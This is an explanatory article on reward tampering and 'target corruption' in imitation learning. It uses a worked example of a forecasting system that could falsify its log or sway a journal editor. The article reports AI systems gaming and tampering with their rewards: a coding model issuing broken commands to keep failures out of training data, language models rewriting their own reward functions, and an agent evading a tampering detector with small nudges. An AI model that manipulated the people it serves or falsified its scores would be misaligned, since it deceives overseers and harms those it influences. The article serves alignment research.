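# Why corrupting an imitation target differs from tampering with a reward channel

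## What it means to score a system on imitating a person

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task by copying how someone performs it. *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) explains that people use it most when they cannot easily write the behaviour they want as a reward function (a rule that gives points for good results). Other systems also imitate people, though they are not usually called imitation learning. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) pointed out that object recognition systems copy the people who labelled the pictures, and translation systems copy translators.

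The system is scored on how closely its output matches what a particular person, the imitation target, does, and training pushes that score up. The score rises when the system imitates the person better. At least in principle, it can also rise when the system interferes with the measurement, which is channel tampering, or changes the person to make them easier to match, which is target corruption.

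Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues argued in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that a system that does what a trusted person would have done, given time to think, should do no worse than that person would with the system's abilities. Researchers proposed imitation as a safe design for this reason. Cohen and Hutter (2025) add in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did so would be a very poor imitation of a human.

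### Ways of computing the score

The simplest method is to copy recorded behaviour. Trainers collect pairs of situations and responses, then adjust the system until it produces the recorded response to each situation. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) lists this method, called behavioural cloning, as one of two main strands of work on learning from recorded actions. Its weakness is that even the same user may not give the same answer twice, as Wu, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *HumanLM*. In their example, a model trained by copying picks up a user's fondness for emojis but misses the point of the comment.

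A log score handles this variation better. The system gives a probability to each thing the person might do, the person acts, and the score is the logarithm of the probability given to what the person did. A probability of 0.9 on the actual event scores about −0.11, and a probability of 0.01 scores about −4.6; closer to zero is better. Overconfidence lowers the average score. If a person says yes 70% of the time, a forecaster who states 0.7 averages −0.61, while one who states 0.9 averages −0.76. Without more information about this person, the best possible average is −0.61. For someone who says yes 90% of the time, it is −0.33.

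So the ceiling of the score depends on the person. This is related to a drawback that Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* mentions, that a log score does not make it easy to see when a model is doing badly in an absolute sense. An average of −0.61 is perfect for one person and poor for another, and a rising average can mean a better forecaster or a more regular person. (Ordinary training of a language model on someone's writing also maximises log probability, word by word, so copying a text record and maximising a log score often come to the same arithmetic.)

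In the other strand, adversarial imitation, a judge tries to tell the imitation from the original, and the system scores by fooling it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, showed a large language model two replies to the same message, one from a real user and one from the system in training, and had it rate from 1 to 7 which one the human wrote. They counted every rating above 5 as a 5, because in preliminary runs the system had learned to produce replies that the judge rated as more human than the real user's. When 360 people later judged the replies, they picked the system's reply as the human one 57% of the time in chat conversations and 50% in Reddit threads.

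A judge can penalize only the flaws it detects. In Arbital's example, a system imitates a person's photographs of cat drawings but hides messages in the pixels. The judge passes the pictures, even though the hidden messages make the imitation wrong in a way that might matter a lot. Researchers also disagree somewhat about who should judge. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) cites evidence that prompted language models are bad at telling real users from AI text, and uses a small purpose-built classifier instead. Wang and colleagues found that their evaluation judge, a prompted language model, matched or beat human annotators in most conditions.

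Some judges instead read the person's real answer next to the system's attempt and grade the similarity. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a model on grades of this kind, and the grades rose throughout training. Meanwhile, the model gave less probability to people's real replies, and human judges picked its replies as the more human ones less often. Training on log probability improved both of the measures that had fallen. Wang and colleagues got the opposite ranking, in which the log-probability reward did worse than both kinds of judge, though they had left out one term of the original method. It seems unsettled which score produces the best imitator, but the first result shows that a score can rise while the imitation gets worse by other measures, even when nobody has tampered with anything.

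### Finished records and live people

The timing of the person's actions matters a good deal. In offline learning, the system trains on answers people have already given, so its outputs can't change the answers it has to match. Wang and colleagues, for example, used existing Reddit threads and a collection of conversations between 1,500 people and chatbots.

In online learning, the system keeps learning while it works beside the person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, described an imitator that is more likely to act alone the more its plausible models of the person agree, and otherwise hands the decision to the person. In their toy example, an imitator recommending restaurants to a travel agency's clients asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps. They prefer online learning to a separate training phase because a system's actions change the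 situations it will meet later. In their model, the person's choices may also depend on the whole history, including what the imitator has done.

Another variation is reinforcement learning, in which the system tries out outputs, receives a number (the reward) for each, and training makes high-reward outputs more frequent. When the reward measures likeness to a person, imitation becomes a reinforcement learning problem. This doesn't require a live person; Wang and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on their finished records.

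A product that programmers use every day has both features. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, runs a model that predicts a programmer's next action and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the model's reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so showing it is better than showing nothing only when p is above 0.25. The company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version to users and collect the data for the next round of training. Acceptance is a loose measure of similarity, because programmers judge whether a suggestion is close enough to what they wanted only after they have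 seen it.

### The reward channel and three places to interfere

The reward channel is everything that carries the score to the system: sensors, records, the scoring program and its output. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) built a reward channel that is easy to follow from end to end. They trained models to predict a person's next action on a phone, using a month of continuous phone use from each of 20 people.

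1. The person does something, such as opening an e-mail.
2. Software saves screenshots of it.
3. A model that reads images turns the screenshots into short descriptions of actions.
4. The descriptions of what the person did after a given moment become the correct answer for that moment.
5. A language model compares the system's prediction with the correct answer and gives a grade from 0 to 1.
6. The training program receives the grade as the reward and adjusts the system.

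Each of these steps can introduce errors even when no one tampers with it. On three ten-minute recordings of computer use annotated by hand, the best version of the automatic descriptions averaged 0.70 when graded against the human ones, and the crudest averaged 0.48. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) distinguish the true reward, which the designers meant to give, from the observed reward, which the system gets.

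Interference is possible at three places along this route.

The score is computed last, at steps 5 and 6. A system that could rewrite the grading program, or overwrite the grade on its way to the training program, would get full marks for any prediction. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, mention a bug in some versions of a Super Mario game that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves. A capable enough system could use it to set its own score. If a system exploits a badly designed scoring rule without changing the rule, they call that gaming rather than tampering. The replies that Wang and colleagues' judge rated as more human than real human replies were examples of gaming in this sense.

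The next place a system could interfere is the record of the person's behaviour, at steps 2 to 4. It could delete the awkward days from the log or arrange for them never to enter it. Something similar happened with Composer, a coding model that Cursor trains on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they used to discard examples in which the model had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The model learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the data and so avoided the bad score. Cursor fixed this by putting the broken commands back in as negative examples. Composer is not an imitator, but an imitator's record has the same weakness.

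The remaining element is the person, at step 1. If the system's output reaches the people it predicts and they drift into narrower, more regular habits, the grades improve even though the screenshots are genuine, the descriptions are right, and the grading program runs as written. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, describe the same possibility in a content recommendation service whose makers judge it by how well it predicts clicks. Such a service can do better by improving its predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict. Taylor and colleagues wanted a measure that scores a system higher the better it imitates a human, and they warned of harmful strategies such as performing brain surgery on the trusted person to find out what he or she would have done.

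Let b be the person's behaviour, r the record of it, q the system's output and s the score. The channel records b as r, then computes s from q and r. The two definitions follow from the parts of this process.

- **Honest improvement** changes q so that it fits b better.
- **Channel tampering** changes r, or the way s comes out of q and r, while b and the fit between q and b stay as they were.
- **Target corruption** changes b, and an accurate channel then correctly registers that q fits it better.

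If an auditor repeated the whole measurement with trusted instruments, a score raised by channel tampering would fall back to its earlier level. A score raised by target corruption would stay high, because the person really does now behave as the system predicted.

Target corruption is narrower than influence, because it covers only changes to the person that raise the system's score. People often change their minds when they hear a good argument, and Krueger and colleagues say they do not want to prevent that.

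### When a system has an incentive

"Incentive" has a narrow technical meaning here. In the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues, a system has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event in turn raises the reward it observes. They check this with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what can affect what. An instrumental incentive in this sense describes the set-up and the score, not what the system wants or what else goes on inside it.

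Both conditions are necessary for a system to have an incentive to change the person it imitates. A program that learns to forecast an editor's decisions from last year's files has no such incentive, because its outputs can't alter decisions already on file. If the editor reads each forecast before deciding, the first condition may hold, but the second still might not. For example, forecasts that only irritated the editor into making erratic decisions would influence the editor but lower the program's score.

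Even where both conditions hold, the behaviour may never appear. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present when the behaviour would improve performance, revealed when the learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued when the learner does it. If a learning algorithm doesn't account for the later effects of its outputs, an incentive can be present but hidden. Changing the algorithm can then reveal the incentive, even though the scoring stays the same.

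## A worked example: falsifying the score and changing the person

Suppose a journal editor accepts 60% of borderline papers, and nothing in the papers shows in advance which ones she will accept. Before each decision, a system states the probability that she will accept the paper, and the journal scores the forecast with the log score. The system can also send her a note about the paper before she decides, which is separate from the forecast and isn't scored.

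If the system leaves the editor alone and always forecasts 0.6, it scores ln 0.6 ≈ −0.5108 when she accepts and ln 0.4 ≈ −0.9163 when she rejects. Its average is:

0.6 × (−0.5108) + 0.4 × (−0.9163) ≈ −0.673

This is the best it can do with an editor like this one. A bolder forecast of 0.95 would average 0.6 × (−0.0513) + 0.4 × (−2.9957) ≈ −1.229, because the penalty for each rejected paper is so large. The log score is proper, meaning that forecasters get their best average by stating the probability they believe. But *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast does not affect the event. McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, and the notes violate it.

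Real editorial decisions are also partly unpredictable. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) reports that when two independent committees judged papers for the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2014, they disagreed on about 25% of acceptance decisions. Two editors who each accepted 60% of borderline papers at random would disagree on 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of them. That is higher, but a conference also receives many papers that are easy to judge.

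### A falsified log

Suppose the system can write to the log. After each decision, it changes its stored forecast to give probability 1 to whatever the editor did. Since ln 1 = 0, the log now shows a perfect score of 0 for every paper.

An auditor recomputes the score from the decision letters and a sealed copy of the original forecasts, and gets −0.673. Luck can't explain the difference, because both figures cover the same papers, so the auditor has good evidence that something interfered with the log.

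The auditor is comparing the observed reward with the true reward, as defined in the 2017 model by Everitt and colleagues. The test works only if the auditor has records that the system can't reach. If the system had also altered the letters and the sealed copy, the auditor would get 0 too.

### A changed editor

Now suppose the log is secure, but the editor reads the notes and they influence her. The system praises each borderline paper until she accepts 95% of them, and it forecasts 0.95 each time:

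0.95 × (−0.0513) + 0.05 × (−2.9957) ≈ −0.199

The auditor repeats the calculation from the real letters and the original forecasts, and also gets −0.199.

| What the system does | Forecast | Papers the editor accepts | Recorded score | Auditor's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts honestly | 0.6 | 60% | −0.673 | −0.673 | 0 |
| Falsifies the log | 0.6 | 60% | 0 | −0.673 | 0.673 |
| Changes the editor | 0.95 | 95% | −0.199 | −0.199 | 0 |

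None of this improvement comes from knowing the editor better. *Performative Prediction* (2023) splits a predictor's error into how well it predicts under existing conditions ("learning") and how far it has moved those conditions in its favour ("steering"). If the error is the negative log score, the 0.95 forecast has an error of 1.229 against the editor as she was before the notes, much worse than the original forecast's 0.673. Steering then reduces the error by about 1.03, to 0.199.

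The direction of the change does not affect the score. If the notes led the editor to reject 95% of borderline papers, the system could also average −0.199 by forecasting 0.05. The system's score improves whenever she becomes more predictable, whether or not her decisions get better.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar case. A newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published. Under the log score, the 60% forecast averages −0.673, while the other two score higher, averaging −0.325 each. So even a system that made only accurate forecasts would have a reason to prefer 10% or 90% to 60%, but the score would give it no reason to choose 10%, the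 forecast that saves the bank, over 90%.

Steering is easier to spot when the system can influence the editor only through its forecast. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models an event whose probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. If the editor saw the forecast and her acceptance rate moved halfway from 60% towards it, the system would do best by forecasting about 0.82. She would then accept about 71% of the papers, and an auditor could see that the forecasts were too high. With a separate note, the system can change the editor and still forecast accurately what she will do, so an auditor could not detect the steering this way.

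A change from 60% to 95% is far larger than the effects researchers have measured in real peer review:

- Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, compared similar papers at the machine learning conference ICLR, some of which had a review that a detector classed as AI-assisted. Borderline papers without such a review had a 73.6% acceptance rate, and having one raised it by 4.9 percentage points.
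- Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, randomly assigned reviewers at another conference, ICML, either to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed limited help. Acceptance rates were almost the same, at 27.0% and 26.5%. But 22.5% of the surveyed reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, which may have hidden some of the effect.
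- The closest match to the editor's notes is a trial at the AAAI conference, which Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. All 22,977 papers under full review got an AI review that the people deciding on them could read. It contained no score or recommendation. Of the reviewers and chairs who answered a survey, 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% disagreed.

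None of these AI systems was scored on predicting the decisions, so the studies show how much AI text sways reviewers when nobody is training the systems to sway them. If a system were scored this way, even a small change in an editor would raise the best score it could get. Moving an editor from 73.6% to 78.5%, for example, would raise the best possible average score from −0.577 to −0.521.

### What an auditor would need to know

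Krueger and colleagues trace this kind of problem to designers who specify the ends but not the means. The journal asked for accurate forecasts and got them. In the 2017 model's terms, the observed reward matches the true reward throughout, as long as "true reward" means the log score on the editor's real decisions. The journal could say it also wanted the system to leave her judgement alone. The two rewards would then differ again, but nobody could calculate the difference from the forecasts and the decisions.

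The auditor needs a standard from outside the score, such as how often the editor would have accepted papers without the notes. Chan's audits use such a standard, penalising the forecaster more the further the forecast is from the uninfluenced probability. Suppose the editor again starts at 60% and her rate moves halfway towards the forecast, but the score is quadratic instead of logarithmic, because Chan gives an exact formula for that case. The best forecast is then 0.65 with a penalty equal to the squared distance, and 0.605 with ten times that penalty. Chan proves that no penalty brings it to exactly 0.6 under any strictly proper scoring rule. A constant score does work, because the penalty is then the only thing the forecaster can affect. This is like paying a human expert a fixed salary and fining them for failed audits, but Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an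 algorithm. The bigger difficulty here is that someone must already know the 60% to calculate the penalty.

Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, imagine a ride-sharing platform that wants to sell an insurer predictions of how much drivers will use its app while driving. The platform makes its predictions, then adjusts its notifications for a week to push each driver towards the predicted figure. The insurer sees real behaviour and accurate predictions, but some drivers have become more dangerous. Shmueli and Tafti conclude that the insurer probably couldn't recover the original accuracy from the manipulated results, because some quantities it would need are hard or impossible to estimate. Ordinary randomised tests by the insurer probably wouldn't reveal the scheme either, since they would spread the affected drivers evenly across both groups.

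*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives another standard. It says that a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it has learned to make different recommendations than it would have if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. For the editor, this would mean comparing the system with one that went through the same training while its notes had no effect on her. Nobody can observe that case directly, but practical substitutes include the editor's decisions on papers for which the journal withheld the system's output, and a record or model of her from an earlier date.

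### When the system cannot match the person

So far the editor has been unpredictable, and the system has forecast her as well as anyone could. A system can also score badly because it cannot do what the person does.

In Christiano's *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, a person trains a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks, but it can copy the failures almost exactly.

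By many natural measures, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time:

- **Chance of doing the same thing.** A robot that always fails matches the person in 5% of trials. A robot that always stacks slowly never does.
- **Difficulty of telling them apart.** Suppose a judge sees one attempt, which is equally likely to come from either. The judge can identify its source 97.5% of the time if the robot always fails, and every time if it always stacks slowly.
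- **KL divergence**, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Measured from the robot's behaviour to the person's, it is about 3.0 if the robot always fails. It is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does that.

The log score doesn't help here because the robot gives zero probability to a 3-second stack, so its average score is minus infinity whatever it does. The trainer wants a slow, successful stack, which the person never produces.

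Having the person operate the robot by remote control would remove this particular mismatch, because the person would then be slow too. But a system can fall short for other reasons, such as too little training data or too small a model. A measure that treated a slow stack as close to a fast one would also help, though a good measure of closeness is harder to find for something like written answers. Christiano suggests falling back on maximisation, for example by having the system maximise a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour.

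In Christiano's case the person stays the same throughout. If the robot could influence the person, it could also do better by moving the person's behaviour towards its own. Christiano doesn't make this argument, but it seems to follow. A robot that always failed could jog the table so that the person failed half the time, and it would then match the person in 50% of trials instead of 5%. It could do better still by getting the person to slow down to 10 seconds, because it could then copy the successes as well.

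The same could happen with the editor. Suppose she decides by checking the proofs, which the system can't follow. A colleague who understood them could predict nearly all of her decisions, but the system's best forecast is still 0.6 and its average score is still −0.673. Its notes might then persuade her to judge papers by something it can measure, such as the number of experiments. If it can now correctly give 61% of the papers a 0.95 chance of acceptance and the rest a 0.05 chance, its average score rises to −0.199. She still accepts 60% of the papers overall, so an auditor who only compared her acceptance rate with the old one would find nothing wrong.

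The formula that Shmueli and Tafti derive for prediction error allows for this. They divide the error into random noise, the variability of a model trained on limited data, and bias, which is the error that remains however much data the model gets. Influence can make people less variable, which reduces the noise. It can also cancel the bias, if it moves people by exactly as much as the model was wrong about them. In their illustration, the platform has fitted a straight line to a curved relationship, and it pushes drivers towards the line. (The formula covers quantities such as hours of app use, and they leave yes-or-no decisions to later work.)

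Sometimes it makes sense for people to become easier to imitate on purpose. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a scheme in which a person and a system both attempt a task, and an evaluator tries to tell which is which. Each tries to pass for the other, but the person must always complete the task. With the blocks, the person could slow down but couldn't start failing on purpose. The person also chooses how to change, whereas in target corruption the system causes the change. The scheme only works if both can do the task in some common way, which would be impossible if, for example, the person could only walk and the system could only crawl.

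## The view that both are one problem of tampering

Some researchers classify both falsifying a log and changing an editor as tampering, though an auditor with clean records can tell them apart. In both cases, the system raises its score without getting better at forecasting the editor the journal started with. The remedy also has the same form, which is to find the route by which the system's action raises the score and redesign the system so that it gains nothing from it.

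### Drawing the routes to the score

Causal influence diagrams show these routes. Square nodes represent the system's decisions, diamonds represent the scores it tries to maximise, and circles represent everything else. An arrow means that the first node can affect the second, except that an arrow into a square shows what the system knows when it makes that decision. The arrows never form a loop.

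The editor's diagram has one square, for the system's action, and one diamond, for its score. Between them are four circles: the forecast, the editor's standards, her decision and the log. Three routes lead from the action to the score:

1. action → forecast → log → score
2. action → log → score
3. action → editor's standards → decision → log → score

On route 1, the system files a better forecast, which is what the journal wants. On route 2, it overwrites an entry in the log. On route 3, its note changes how the editor judges papers, and the log records her decisions correctly. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter similarly divide the routes in a small game into those they want the system to use and those they don't. On the unifying view, routes 2 and 3 both belong in the unwanted group.

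Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give an exact test for whether a system has an incentive to control something. Start with a system that already acts as well as it can. Leave its action in place, but replace one variable, X, with the value X would have had if the system had taken some other action d. The system has an *instrumental control incentive* on X if this swap changes its expected score under every optimal policy:

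E[score with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[score]

Suppose the log is secure, and the notes can move the editor to accept at most 95% of borderline papers. The system sends the notes, forecasts 0.95 and scores −0.199 on average. If the editor had kept the standards she would have had without the notes, the same forecasts would average −1.229, so by the test the system has an incentive to control her standards. Now suppose the log is open and the editor never reads the notes. The system overwrites its stored forecasts and averages 0. If the log were as it would have been without the overwriting, the average would be −0.673 at best, so by the same test the system has an incentive to control the log.

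They also prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the score. Without such a path, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect the score, and the swap changes nothing. So designers can remove the incentive by cutting the path on either side of X. The journal could hide the notes from the editor, or score the forecasts against something that doesn't depend on her present standards. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), for example, the system has no incentive to control a "delicate" part of the world if that part doesn't influence the reward.

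An arrow only means that one thing can affect another. The editor's diagram would contain route 3 even if she ignored the notes. A diagram can therefore show that an incentive is absent but never that one is present, as Everitt and colleagues point out in their work on reward tampering. It also doesn't show how strong an incentive is.

### Tampering as a broken condition

Someone still has to decide which routes are unwanted. In the 2021 version of their reward tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues do this with "intended conditions", which designers assume, often implicitly, will hold while the system runs. Designers also assume that if these conditions hold, the computed reward will match the reward they intended, or eventually come to match it. A system tampers with its reward function if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail.

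Their example is a small grid on which a system pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the program starts out rewarding rocks. A user corrects the program if the system passes the user's square. Two tiles switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1 when the system steps on them. The designers intend the system not to avoid the user or step on the tiles. A standard reinforcement learning system sets both rewards to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

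Walking around the user counts as tampering even though the system touches no code. Reward functions often learn from human feedback, and Everitt and colleagues use the term "feedback tampering" for influencing how people train or update them. As a possible present-day case, they cite computer scientist Stuart Russell's 2019 suggestion that social media algorithms influence their users' emotional state to get more likes. They write that if this is true and the algorithms are meant to serve useful content, then the algorithms already tamper with their reward process. The likes are real and the program counts them correctly, so this example is much closer to the changed editor than to the falsified log.

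The definition extends easily to the editor. Once the journal adds the condition that the notes must not change her standards, a system that flatters her into accepting 95% of papers breaks a condition, just as it would by overwriting the log. Everitt and colleagues prefer removing the incentive to tamper over defending against tampering, because they expect a capable enough system to find ways around most defences, such as isolating or encrypting the reward process. Two of their methods are "current-RF optimization", where the system evaluates every possible future with its current reward function, and "belief-based rewards", which depend on what the system believes about the world instead of on its raw observations.

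Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, take the unification furthest. REALab is a simulated 3D world in which feedback reaches the system only through objects that it can move, typically pairs of blocks whose distance apart stores a number. When they use this world to model a personal assistant, the blocks represent the user, and pushing a block can represent either changing the user's preferences or corrupting what the user reports. They don't separate the two because, if the system observes the same feedback either way, changing the function that produces the feedback is no different from changing the function's output every time. One of their examples of tampering is an assistant that gets its user hooked on games because the user's preferences are then easier to predict and so easier to satisfy.

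This requires a suitable baseline. In their model of the assistant, the true reward is the user's satisfaction according to idealised preferences from before any manipulation. With this kind of baseline, the changed editor also leaves a gap of 1.03 between the score on her present decisions and the score on those she would have made without the notes. This gap looks just like the one a falsified log leaves, although the journal can't calculate it without knowing how she used to decide.

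### Standards that the system can rig

An imitator learns its standard of success from the same person whose behaviour determines its score. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study a more general version of this situation, in which a system learns its reward function while also trying to maximise it. They define two properties that the learning process can have:

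- It is **unriggable** if the reward function that the system can expect to learn, averaged over the possible outcomes, is the same whatever the system does.
- It is **uninfluenceable** if facts about the world settle the reward function, or at least its probabilities, and the system's actions can only help it find out what those facts are.

The running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is easier, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the goal is banking and 1 if it is medicine. Whether the child can rig the process depends on what the parents would say.

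| What the parents would say | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother says banker, the father says doctor | 10 | 1 | riggable |
| Each says either, with equal chances, independently | 5.5 | 5.5 | unriggable but influenceable |
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | uninfluenceable |

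In the first case, the child is picking a career by picking which parent to ask, and isn't really learning anything. The child would even give up points to make that choice. If asking the mother lost the child 1 point whichever career followed, asking her would still bring 9 points instead of 1.

The other two cases have the same averages. But when the parents answer independently, they sometimes disagree. The right career then depends on which parent the child asks, so no fact about the family determines it beforehand.

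Armstrong and colleagues also trained a simple learning system on a grid version of the example. When both parents would have said "doctor", the system learned not to ask. Without an answer, it counted each career as half right, so it went for the banker's money and scored 4.9 points by its own measure. Judged by the answer either parent would have given, the same behavior scored −0.1.

An unriggable process can still be manipulated. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and the program is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance of a reward for a white victory is 1/2 with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program makes the swap.

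In these terms, an editor who reads the notes is a riggable source. The system's best average is −0.673 if it leaves her alone and −0.199 if it doesn't. The editor who switched from checking proofs to counting experiments is a rough parallel to the chess case, because she still accepted 60% of papers but her decisions on particular papers changed. In a comment under Armstrong's post *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*, a reader similarly guesses that being unriggable is like having no effect on average, and being uninfluenceable is like having no effect in any individual case.

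The post itself translates Everitt and colleagues' reward tampering model into the "Pitfalls" model, which gives the unifying view some support. In both models, the system infers a reward function from the data it receives, and the mathematics is the same whether the data are log entries or a person's actions.

Armstrong and colleagues can make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the system aim for what it would have learned had it followed some fixed default policy. They acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal in advance. This seems a serious drawback for a journal that wants its editor to go on developing her judgement and its system to keep up with her.

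### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tries to remove the incentive to tamper by changing the training method. It starts from approval training, in which a supervisor rates how good an action is, taking its later consequences into account. The system chooses whichever action it expects to be rated highest, without planning further ahead. Ordinarily the supervisor rates the action the system has just taken, so an action that corrupts the rating benefits from the corruption.

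In decoupled approval, the system draws two actions independently from the same policy at each step. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and training uses only the supervisor's answer.

Suppose honest work deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating. In ordinary approval training, tampering gets 10 and honest work gets 1. Now suppose a system with decoupled approval currently tampers half the time. Tampering then adds an average of 5 to the rating of whichever action the system asks about, so honest work averages 6 and tampering averages 5. Honest work leads by 1 point, as it would if nobody could corrupt the ratings.

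Uesato and colleagues prove that this works if the corruption adds the same amount whatever the system asks about. They think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for actions that specifically raise their own ratings, which they call self-aggrandizing. Persuasion could easily have this effect. A note that praises a paper may also improve the editor's opinion of such notes, and she would then approve of them whenever the system asked.

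They tested the method in REALab, on a task where the system collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point each. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10, and collecting it ends the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the feedback stored in the blocks differed from the true feedback by more than 10 at any point.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average task score |
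|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Training on true rewards that the system can't reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The approval figures in the table are for one of the two learning algorithms tested. With the other, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. A rate of 6% is probably close to the rate of accidental bumping, since the system trained on secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks.

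The detector's failure supports the preference for removing incentives to tamper over blocking ways to tamper. The system learned to nudge the two blocks a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector. But decoupling accounts for only part of the improvement, because most of the drop from 78% already appears with ordinary approval. In that setup the system doesn't plan ahead, so it never seeks out chances to tamper. It collects apples as intended until it happens to come close to a block, and then grabs it.

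In these experiments, the approval came from a neural network that Uesato and colleagues had already trained on the true rewards, not from a human, and nothing the system did could change how that network assigned approval. They also tested imitation learners, and Kumar and colleagues report that an online one gathered apples and left the blocks alone. In theory, it could have set the blocks so that it always observed the same demonstrations, which would be easier to copy, but Kumar and colleagues weren't sure whether its training method should lead to that. Uesato and colleagues leave for future work cases like the editor's, in which a system's actions influence the person demonstrating.

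These results are from 2020, and some later experiments test close relatives of the method. *MONA* (2025) also stops the system from planning ahead, and adds to the reward an overseer's estimate of how much each action improves future prospects. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced one of its tests, a grid game in which the system can score twice if it blocks a camera. The system cheated this way in 91.5% of cases under standard reinforcement learning and in none under MONA. However, the overseer rates the action the system takes, so the result is little evidence about decoupling.

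Tampering has also occurred in language models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. The models then sometimes rewrote their own reward functions (in fewer than 1% of cases), and further training didn't eliminate the behaviour. The review leaves open whether models would do this under more natural conditions. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studies this kind of cheating by giving a model write access to the tests that grade its code.

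In all of these experiments, the system interferes with blocks, a camera or a program. These results are good evidence that incentives on route 2 matter and that a change in training can remove them. Extending the conclusion to route 3 requires assuming that people respond to influence roughly as blocks respond to a push.

### Which changes to the editor are wrong

Suppose a note points out that a paper's main result rests on an arithmetic error, and the editor rejects the paper. In the diagram, this note takes the same path as flattery. It affects the editor, she decides differently, and the log records her decision. It might also improve the system's score in the same way, if an editor who knows about the errors is easier to predict. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calls this kind of incentive analysis descriptive, because it takes a causal graph as given and works out what a system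 has an incentive to do. It doesn't address whether the editor was informed or fooled.

The journal doesn't face this problem with the log, because a forecaster has no good reason to rewrite an old entry. The condition can be that it never does. The equivalent condition for the editor, that the system never influences her, would also rule out the note about the arithmetic error. A milder condition would have to specify which influences are acceptable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests several constraints, including limits on how much a system may influence people's preferences and a requirement that people endorse the changes on reflection, but it offers them as only one possible set.

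Kasirzadeh and Evans ran into the same difficulty with recommender systems. Using causal influence diagrams, they found a path from recommendations through users' interests to the reward, and concluded that researchers still need a better way to tell natural changes in those interests from ones the system induced. They also reject classifying changes to the user as reward tampering, because their model treats the user as part of the environment rather than the reward function. They call changing the user "transition tampering" and argue that most known remedies for reward tampering don't carry over to it.

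## The view that they differ: protections that fail when the person can change

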